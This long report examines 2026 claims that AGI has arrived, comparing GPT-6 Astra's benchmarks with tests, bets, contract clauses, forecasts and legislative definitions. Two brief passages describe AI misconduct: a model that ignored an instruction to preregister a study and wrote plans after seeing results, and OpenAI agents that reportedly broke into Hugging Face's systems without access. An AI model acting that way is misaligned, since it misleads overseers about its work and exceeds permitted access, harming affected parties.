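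### "I do think we're there"

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had already announced AGI once in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in March whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of a billion dollars. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, noting that Fridman hadn't asked for the company to stay that valuable. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he was thinking of a briefly popular app, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Fridman's question at least provided a test, but a system could pass it with one lucky app and be useless at almost everything else.

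R&D World also quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying at about the same time that he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years. He expected it to still be jagged, far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, but able to do almost any intellectual task that a person does with a computer.

On 3 September he presented GPT-6 Astra to reporters and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. According to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when reporters pressed him. In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Business Standard notes, however, that OpenAI's launch materials made no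 formal claim of AGI.

Brockman gave no standard in September, but he had given one in the spring. By OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. The improvement is large, but Astra's score on this test and its 41.4 per cent on office workflows fall well short of the "almost any" task in Brockman's standard. People might fail some of these tasks too, so the comparison also needs their scores.

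Averaging Astra's test results makes its launch look much less important. Goldstuck reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's main index, which combines many tests into one number. That was the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points less than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Yet its score on office workflows had more than doubled, from 18.1 per cent. Anyone who thinks Astra is AGI and its predecessor wasn't must be giving extra weight to the abilities that improved.

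Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on Sunday 6 September. Fortune (2026) reports that he credited 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting a post that had said 300,000. Within hours Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus as calling the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He does, since Nvidia sells more chips if buyers believe him. The claim could still be true, but readers had only Huang's word for it.

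### Astra beside the older tests

A few days later the AGI Society, which organizes the field's annual conferences, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, so it compares Astra's public results with tests that researchers have proposed, including Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, ARC-AGI and Google DeepMind's levels.

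Nobody had tested Astra on several parts of the comparison. The imitation game row, for instance, only includes evidence from earlier GPT models. The same is true of the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. Astra's strong results come from mathematics, computer use, games and professional tasks, the areas that OpenAI and the benchmark makers had chosen to measure.

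The AGI Society also addresses a confusion in many such claims, which is to treat the abilities of a company's separate systems as if they belonged to one. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. But a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. A company that has one system for proving theorems and another for operating spreadsheets may still not have a general system.

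The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to Astra could check this prediction. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also rejected Brockman's claim, but because she thinks no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge a system against. If she is right, no test result could confirm or refute the claim, including failures of the kind Walsh expects.

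### A bet on ten tasks

In his reply to Huang, Marcus pointed to a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that an AI able to do eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

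Four of the tasks need only an ordinary adult's abilities:

- follow a new film, including the jokes and the plot twist;
- do the same for a new novel;
- write short biographies and obituaries without making things up;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.

Two need an expert:

- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.

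Four are at the limit of what the best people can do:

- write a book that could win a Pulitzer Prize;
- write a screenplay that could win an Oscar;
- make a discovery that could win a Nobel Prize;
- turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

Even a system that did the first six tasks perfectly would need two from the last group to win the bet. Hardly any human could do that, so a system that loses could still equal a well-educated adult. Forrester complains that Marcus helped write one definition of AGI and then switched to tasks that look more like superintelligence. This is a weakness in the bet as a reply to Huang, but winning it would be good evidence of generality, because few people would deny that a system that won was general.

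Although the tasks are hard, the rules let developers adapt a system to each one, using up to about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, as long as they don't use ten completely separate systems. A system could therefore succeed without being able to learn a new job by itself. Marcus and Brundage also left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that advances in robotics wouldn't decide the result.

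The judges have until at least the end of 2027 to decide. ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence for the video-game task, although its games are far simpler than commercial ones. The Navier-Stokes work is evidence for the proof task, but to succeed a system would have to convert 20 papers from different fields without a single failure. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning, before any of the models in this dispute existed.

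### The case that AGI is already here

The best arguments that AGI has arrived predate Astra and don't depend on it. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig published an essay declaring that AGI was already here. Their main evidence, as Musser summarises it, was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, and later computers are better, but it was already general.

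Agüera y Arcas has since added an explanation of why training on text had this effect. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains access to everything else. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients who lose it after brain damage can still play chess or compose music. He argues that language models have no such division, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly themselves.

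The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made a similar case in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. They argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since nobody demands either of people, and that it doesn't require a humanlike way of thinking. They add that we credit a stranger with general intelligence after a short conversation, and that there is far more evidence than that for current models, from their performance in examinations, research mathematics and dozens of languages.

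Together, these arguments are hard to dismiss. Nearly every gap that critics point to can also be found in some plainly intelligent person. Blind people can't read a chart by eye, Henry Molaison couldn't form new memories, and many clever people would supervise a builder badly. It seems unfair to disqualify a machine for gaps that don't disqualify a person.

The argument's weak point is that no single person has all of these gaps. General intelligence may be compatible with lacking one of these abilities but not with lacking five. A defender can answer that the models also have strengths no person has, and that these make up for the gaps. That may be right, but then the argument, like GPT-5's total score, depends on a choice about how far strengths can offset weaknesses.

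The idea that language ability leads to every other ability is partly a factual claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. Models that write excellent reports still did badly on freelance projects in animation and 3D design, even when they could use professional software. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing for him that he couldn't have done himself, though it was faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

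### The case that it isn't

Todd argued in early 2026 that current AI fails four of the most prominent definitions: Google DeepMind's Competent level, the ten-domain score, and the definitions from OpenAI's charter and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton's requires a system to be at least as good as people at nearly all the cognitive things they do. All four require success nearly everywhere or at most kinds of work, so a list of ordinary things that AI does badly is strong evidence that it doesn't meet them.

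His list included managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. AI systems also struggled to navigate websites, fly a drone, run a vending machine while customers tried to cheat them, and judge how sure they were of a statement. He added that the best models couldn't beat a children's Pokémon game.

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. GPT-5.6 Sol finished a Pokémon game, and Astra is much better than earlier models at operating a computer. Todd was describing the models of his time, so this doesn't refute him, and several of his other examples still seem to hold. But it does suggest that better models could settle his disagreement with Brockman, since Todd would presumably change his mind if the remaining gaps closed. Agüera y Arcas applied the word AGI to models that had all of these gaps, so his view doesn't depend on closing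 them.

Forrester, a consultancy, agrees with most of Todd's facts but concludes, unlike him, that AGI is here. It thinks Astra's learning lasts for only one session and that the model is a poor collaborator over months. Its reason for saying AGI has arrived is that the first of its four stages requires only software that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which most researchers would call narrow AI.

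### Jagged AGI

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, took a position between the two in November 2026, after early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In his newsletter One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as an AI that is "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only part of the work. He calls Fable "almost" AGI by this definition, or "Jagged AGI".

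Mollick gave the model large and vague assignments. It turned a tiny keyboard with a few lights into a games console at the first attempt, although he could find no public instructions for this. When he asked for a business that would earn at least 20,000 dollars a year for 20 minutes of his time a month, it considered 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. It then proposed a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about planned parks and water projects. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of business students had produced the plan. The model estimated the chance of success at 20 to 40 per cent, and he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.

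The weaknesses were less obvious than invented facts or arithmetic errors. He asked for an enjoyable version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model's first attempt was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game with bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of his complaint, but did not identify any of them unprompted.

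It also wrote a research paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17 per cent in Colorado, where the fee fell from 50 dollars to one. Mollick considered the design clever and the paper better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also told the model to preregister the study, which means publishing the plan before seeing the results. It didn't, and some of its plans were written after the first results. A reader who judged only the finished paper might never notice this failure, which a university would take very seriously.

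These are one expert's impressions of a handful of projects. He didn't repeat the assignments or have people do them, and nobody has fully checked the paper. His impressions are still useful because benchmarks rarely test whether a system can detect when its work is dull or far too long. They are also consistent with Epoch AI's later round of office tasks, in which Fable 5.2 didn't meet the standard for an employee.

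Whether "jagged AGI" makes sense again depends on how the criteria are combined. If AGI requires every ability, the term is a contradiction, because a jagged system has deep gaps by definition. If AGI means doing well at most tasks, a system can qualify despite deep gaps in the rest. People are also jagged when measured against machines, since a calculator beats everyone at long division. As with the payroll systems, gaps are easier to manage when they are predictable. Mollick suspects that he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week, but this would work well only if he knew when that work was needed.

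### Facts and definitions

If both sides had every test result they wanted, they could settle Walsh's prediction about eight-year-olds and the question of whether Fable could have run its business. Agüera y Arcas and Todd would probably still disagree, because they differ over how many gaps a general intelligence may have. We can't tell whether test results would settle the dispute over Huang's post until he says what he means by AGI.

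The table answers the same question for each criterion. Its verdicts compare systems with competent people, and a reader who chose a different comparison could reasonably change several of them.

| Criterion | Best current evidence | Verdict | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| An educated adult's full range of mental abilities | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with nothing for storing memories | Unmet by GPT-5 | Fact: how newer models with saved notes would score. Definition: whether strengths can offset gaps |
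| Paid work at a computer | GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of comparisons on GDPval; Fable 5 completed 15.8% of freelance projects | Partly met | Fact: how models do when they have to find the context themselves. Definition: what counts as "most" work |
| Physical work | The ten-domain score, the bet and both work benchmarks leave it out | Untested | Definition: whether AGI needs it |
| A competent person's reliability | Reliability improved only a little between early 2024 and mid-2026 | Unmet | Fact: how often people fail at the same jobs |
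| Learning a new skill from little practice | Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Partly met | Fact: how much it had practised on similar games. Definition: whether pretraining counts as experience |
| Learning on the job | Claude Opus 5.5 improved at text games about as much as very good human players, over a handful of attempts | Partly met | Fact: what happens over months. Definition: whether saved notes count as learning |
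| Doing the research for a successor | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research by the company's own count; graders rejected both papers by Opus 4.8 | Partly met | Fact: how human researchers would do with the same deadline. Definition: whether AGI needs an expert's skill |
| Progress that keeps speeding itself up | METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before; a rough estimate puts the loop below the self-sustaining level | Unmet | Fact: how much each better model speeds up research. Definition: whether this is a property of the system at all |
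| Eight of the ten tasks in the bet | The judges have not ruled | Untested | Fact: how many tasks current systems can do. Definition: whether AGI needs prize-winning work |

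## Where a definition has consequences, and the case for dropping the term

Most people can leave those disagreements open, but Microsoft couldn't, because for several years some of its rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Forecasters also need a definition, because nobody can score a prediction about an undefined event. So do legislators who want to make building AGI punishable by prison.

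### The clause in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. The board would use the definition in OpenAI's charter, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI would therefore both interpret the definition and benefit from deciding that it had been met.

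In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could earn about 100 billion dollars in total profit, the most that its earliest investors were entitled to. Profit is a poor substitute for intelligence, though it is easier to measure. Google's parent company made about that much in 2024, largely by selling advertising, while a highly intelligent system sold at a loss might never qualify. The reported definition also covered systems that *could* earn the money, so the companies might still have disagreed about projected profits.

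OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement in October 2025, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), which reconstructs the history from public statements. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Until it did, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. The panel reduced the conflict of interest, but the announcement did not specify a test for the panel to apply.

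In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. They didn't give a reason, and Aguilera Briones points out that the public documents don't show whether the panel still has a role. When Greg Brockman said in September that OpenAI was "there", much less money depended on whether he was right.

### How the definition moves the date

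Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has two popular questions about AGI. The easier one is when a "weakly general" AI will exist. To count, a single system must pass a typed imitation game by the standards of the Loebner Prize, an old contest, and score 90 per cent on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. It must also match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

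The harder question, about the "first general AI system", requires the system to pass a two-hour imitation game in which the judges can send pictures and sound and try hard to identify the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions. It has to average 90 per cent on exam questions from dozens of subjects, with at least 75 per cent in each, and solve 90 per cent of interview-style programming problems at the first attempt.

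In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions gave August 2028 for the first system and October 2032 for the second. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported much later median dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good forecasting record. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

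The experts' date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and their median estimate of that chance was 80 per cent. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 per cent, so without the assumption, her date would be later than 2050.

It is hard to say how much of the 22-year spread comes from the definitions. The two Metaculus questions drew similar numbers of forecasters on the same site, so most of the four years between them probably reflects the harder tasks. Experts and superforecasters were only three years apart on the institute's definition, which suggests that the choice of forecasters matters less than the choice of definition. But Metaculus's volunteers are a third group and may be more optimistic. The institute's definition also isn't stricter in every way, since it doesn't require a robot. The simplest way to separate the effect of the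 definitions from that of the forecasters would be to ask the same people for forecasts under all three definitions.

An older survey of AI researchers shows how much wording can matter. Aguilera Briones cites its median of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, though it is hard to see which jobs such machines couldn't take over. Some respondents may reasonably have thought that a job is more than a list of tasks, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

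A criterion can also push a forecast date later for reasons unrelated to ability. Metaculus's easier question requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Training data drawn from much of the internet probably contains many more, so a model could excel at maths and still not qualify. A forecaster therefore has to predict whether anyone will choose to build and test a system that meets this condition.

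### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. They don't have to change existing regulations or contracts. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

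Researchers already used "super intelligence" to mean AI that far surpasses people, as Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'*. The full text of Trump's executive order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the phrase the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter meets this definition, so federal agencies should now call it super intelligence.

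The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition. The definition has to reflect the capabilities the order describes, such as amplifying "human ingenuity" and unlocking "new forms of creativity", but neither phrase gives a tester much to measure. The proposal was due by 28 November, though the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public. No text seems to have appeared by the start of December.

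Only Congress can change the statute, and a new definition could alter which products existing laws cover. Suppose a law requires agencies to check any AI they use to screen job applicants, and Congress then limits the term "AI" to systems with exceptional abilities. A simple program that ranks CVs might no longer need checking, although it would be as likely as before to reject good candidates.

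Trump has gone further in public than in the order. In late November he said that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* reports that he didn't explain how or for whom.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued his own order the day after, telling state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Newsom accuses those behind the new name in his order of failing to deal with the technology's risks, according to Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*. A company that sells the same program to both governments may now need two names for it. The two governments could create a more serious problem if they began to mean different things by the names.

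Six days before Trump's order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to outlaw artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and people would face up to 20 years in prison.

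The first part of this definition is close to what most people mean by AGI, and it leaves the same questions open. A prosecutor could argue that GPT-5's strengths cover a broad range, and a defence lawyer could call a psychologist to testify about its weak memory. Researchers would need to know beforehand which of them was right, because they could face 20 years in prison. The second part is closer to what the bill's sponsors fear, but testers would need a safe way to find out whether a system could overthrow a government.

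### Who gains from an early verdict

Under the original contract, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. Aguilera Briones observes that one company can want to make both claims, since saying AGI is near helps it raise money and saying AGI is far off helps it avoid regulation. OpenAI's chief executive has publicly questioned whether the term is useful while his company raises capital on the promise of building AGI. If the Sanders and Casar bill had been law in September, the statement "Welcome to the AGI era" might have been an admission of violating it.

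Critics have an interest in the outcome too. A scientist who has said for years that language models are a dead end will look better if AGI is declared late. These motives don't make anyone's claims false, but they are a good reason not to let any of these people choose the test after seeing the results.

OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate a clause that no longer suited them, but many others affected by a definition have no say in it. A government that copied a laboratory's definition into law could change its own law, but not how the laboratory later revised the definition. Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about Latin America, where the 19 countries covered by a regional index account for about 6.6 per cent of the world's output but receive 1.12 per cent of its investment in AI. These countries can't easily build rival laboratories, but they could afford a small team of experts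 to examine a foreign definition before adopting it.

### Whatever machines haven't done yet

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck's remark about checkers describes this pattern, which is called the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler put it more briefly: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Reading printed text and finding the quickest route across a city were once research problems in AI, but few people now think of a scanner or a satnav as intelligent.

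If critics drop a task from the list every time a machine masters it, no machine can ever qualify. But sometimes they are right to drop one. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, but it could only play chess. It was sensible to conclude that chess needs less general intelligence than Hofstadter had thought.

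One can distinguish this kind of learning from an excuse by asking what the critic now expects. If a critic says that a chess program will fail at contract law because it merely searches through moves, others can check. They have no prediction to check if the critic says only that the latest success "isn't really intelligence".

Enthusiasts can also move the standard, by lowering it. A company might start with a definition that covers most paid work, then announce success because its system did well on games and coding tests. Marcus and Brundage guarded against both raising and lowering the standard by writing down their ten tasks three years before the deadline.

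### Scoring the definitions

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed a way to compare definitions by whether they could settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. He grades each as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test;
- whether success requires breadth, across fields chosen in advance or in unfamiliar conditions;
- whether the definition makes clear if a system must set its own goals;
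- whether it specifies the people or standard for comparison;
- whether the rule keeps the same meaning over time, without changes after the results are known.

He doesn't combine the grades into a total, because that would hide the disagreements he wants people to see. He also asks, without grading the answers, who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule.

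He then considered a claim he had written himself, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He applied five kinds of definition to it, as well as the option of refusing to define AGI.

| Kind of definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at a set of tasks | partial | low | low | low | low | It can, if everyone accepts the choice of tasks |
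| Replacing workers (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | Unclear without evidence about jobs |
| Google DeepMind's levels | partial | high | high | partial | partial | No, only "Emerging" |
| The ten-domain score | high | high | partial | high | partial | No |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial | No |
| No definition possible | low | – | – | – | – | No verdict |

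The pattern supports one of his main points, that a vague definition makes it easier to declare AGI. The claim rests on tests of only a selection of tasks, but it sounds convincing because it mentions a well-educated adult, who has a memory and can learn a new job.

Some of the testability grades are too generous. The ten-domain score is rated high partly because psychologists have a century of experience with such tests, but that experience helps less when each tester chooses the questions. Chollet's definition gets the same grade because of the ARC tests. But ARC Prize itself doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of AGI, so competent people could agree on GPT-6 Astra's scores and still disagree about whether it meets the definition.

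The lowest grades also need some caution. Aguilera Briones wrote the definition in the first row as a typical example, not one that a particular person had proposed, and a version that fixed its tasks and comparison group beforehand would do better. His evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, so the verdict for efficient learning predates Astra's results. He chose the definitions and graded them alone, and he acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same grades.

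The criteria also suit only one purpose. A contract or a criminal law needs a definition that settles disputes. A safety rule should take effect early, even if that means some false alarms, while a forecaster wants a definition she can connect to measurable trends. Aguilera Briones recognises these other purposes and expects them to change how much each criterion matters. A definition that works very well for one purpose could be useless for another, which is a reason to doubt that a single term can serve them all.

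### AGI as a milestone and as a goal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that a declaration of AGI would give nobody a reason to act. When the atomic bomb was tested in 1945, everyone present could see that it worked, and its military importance was immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no such moment for AGI. If AGI means a certain level of ability, a system could reach it with little immediate effect, because firms take decades to reorganise their work around a new technology. If it means transforming the economy, people could recognise it only long afterwards.

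They also think that people who worry about AGI often confuse capability with power. A system may be able to run a bank, but it can't do so until someone gives it access to the accounts, and society can control that step. In their view, governments and businesses should prepare for gradual change whatever the companies announce.

Microsoft's contract is an obvious counterexample, since a declaration would have changed who could use OpenAI's technology. But the two companies had created that consequence themselves, and they later removed most of it. A more serious objection is that a laboratory that builds an excellent automated AI researcher can put it to work the same day, without waiting for the rest of the economy. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before suggests that some effects can come well before wide adoption. The July 2026 attack on Hugging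 Face, a company that hosts AI models, also weakens the distinction between capability and power, because OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems although nobody had given them access.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that sharing the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who are building different things. They add that it lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for, since a general system is supposedly for everything, and that researchers can end up pursuing a goal because it attracts money and attention, whether or not it is the best one. They want researchers to pursue several more specific goals and to involve more people in choosing them.

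The history of language models is partial evidence that a broad aim can be productive even when nobody can define success. Researchers trained models to predict all kinds of text and got systems that could translate, summarise and program, while many earlier projects had aimed at just one of these tasks. But those researchers could measure how well their models predicted the next word, and they didn't need an agreed definition of AGI to make progress.

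### Narrower thresholds

One alternative is to name the particular ability that matters. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses the term "automated coder" for a system that could replace the entire programming staff of a leading AI company. In principle, a company could test for this by giving the same project to programmers without AI and to AI without programmers, and comparing their progress. This ability is much easier to check for than roughly the breadth of human ability. The test still wouldn't show how much faster research would go if chips were scarce.

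Lawmakers are also considering narrower triggers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. The draft reportedly covers AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, and someone will have to define "little". Anthropic's index, which estimates how much of the company's research Claude leads, offers a possible measure, but a regulator would be unlikely to let the company rate itself.

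The voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on the day of the renaming order also avoids the question of what counts as AGI. According to Arnold & Porter, it calls for every company that trains and deploys the most advanced models, known as frontier models, to monitor them for abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An auditor can investigate whether a model helps people make a pathogen without deciding whether the model is an AGI.

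Narrow thresholds miss dangers that nobody thought to list. A model might pass every test for cyberattacks and pathogens and still be able to manipulate an election. A definition based on breadth would give some warning of unlisted dangers, because a system that can do almost anything a person can do can probably also do most kinds of harm a person can. A regulator could use both, with specific tests for the known dangers and a broad measure to decide which models need closer examination.

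Dropping the term wouldn't guarantee clearer language. Companies and governments would still want an impressive name for their latest systems, and a replacement such as "Super Intelligence" is no clearer.

### Driving to the Bay Area

The best defence of the term is that a vague goal can still show which way to go. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares such a goal to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Someone leaving New York can drive west for days before it matters whether she is going to Oakland or San Jose, and she needs an address only when she gets close.

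This explains why the term was useful in 2002, when Goertzel and his colleagues wanted to distinguish their work from chess programs. They could see that chess programs weren't bringing them much closer to AGI without settling whether an AGI could make coffee. The same point also answers part of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' complaint, because people with different goals can share most of the work of reaching them.

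But a rough definition is enough only while AGI is still far off. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago, Mollick thinks it has almost arrived, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect it around 2050. Some of them mean different things by the term. A contract or a criminal law also needs a precise definition from the start, however far off AGI is, because the people bound by it have to know what will count as AGI.
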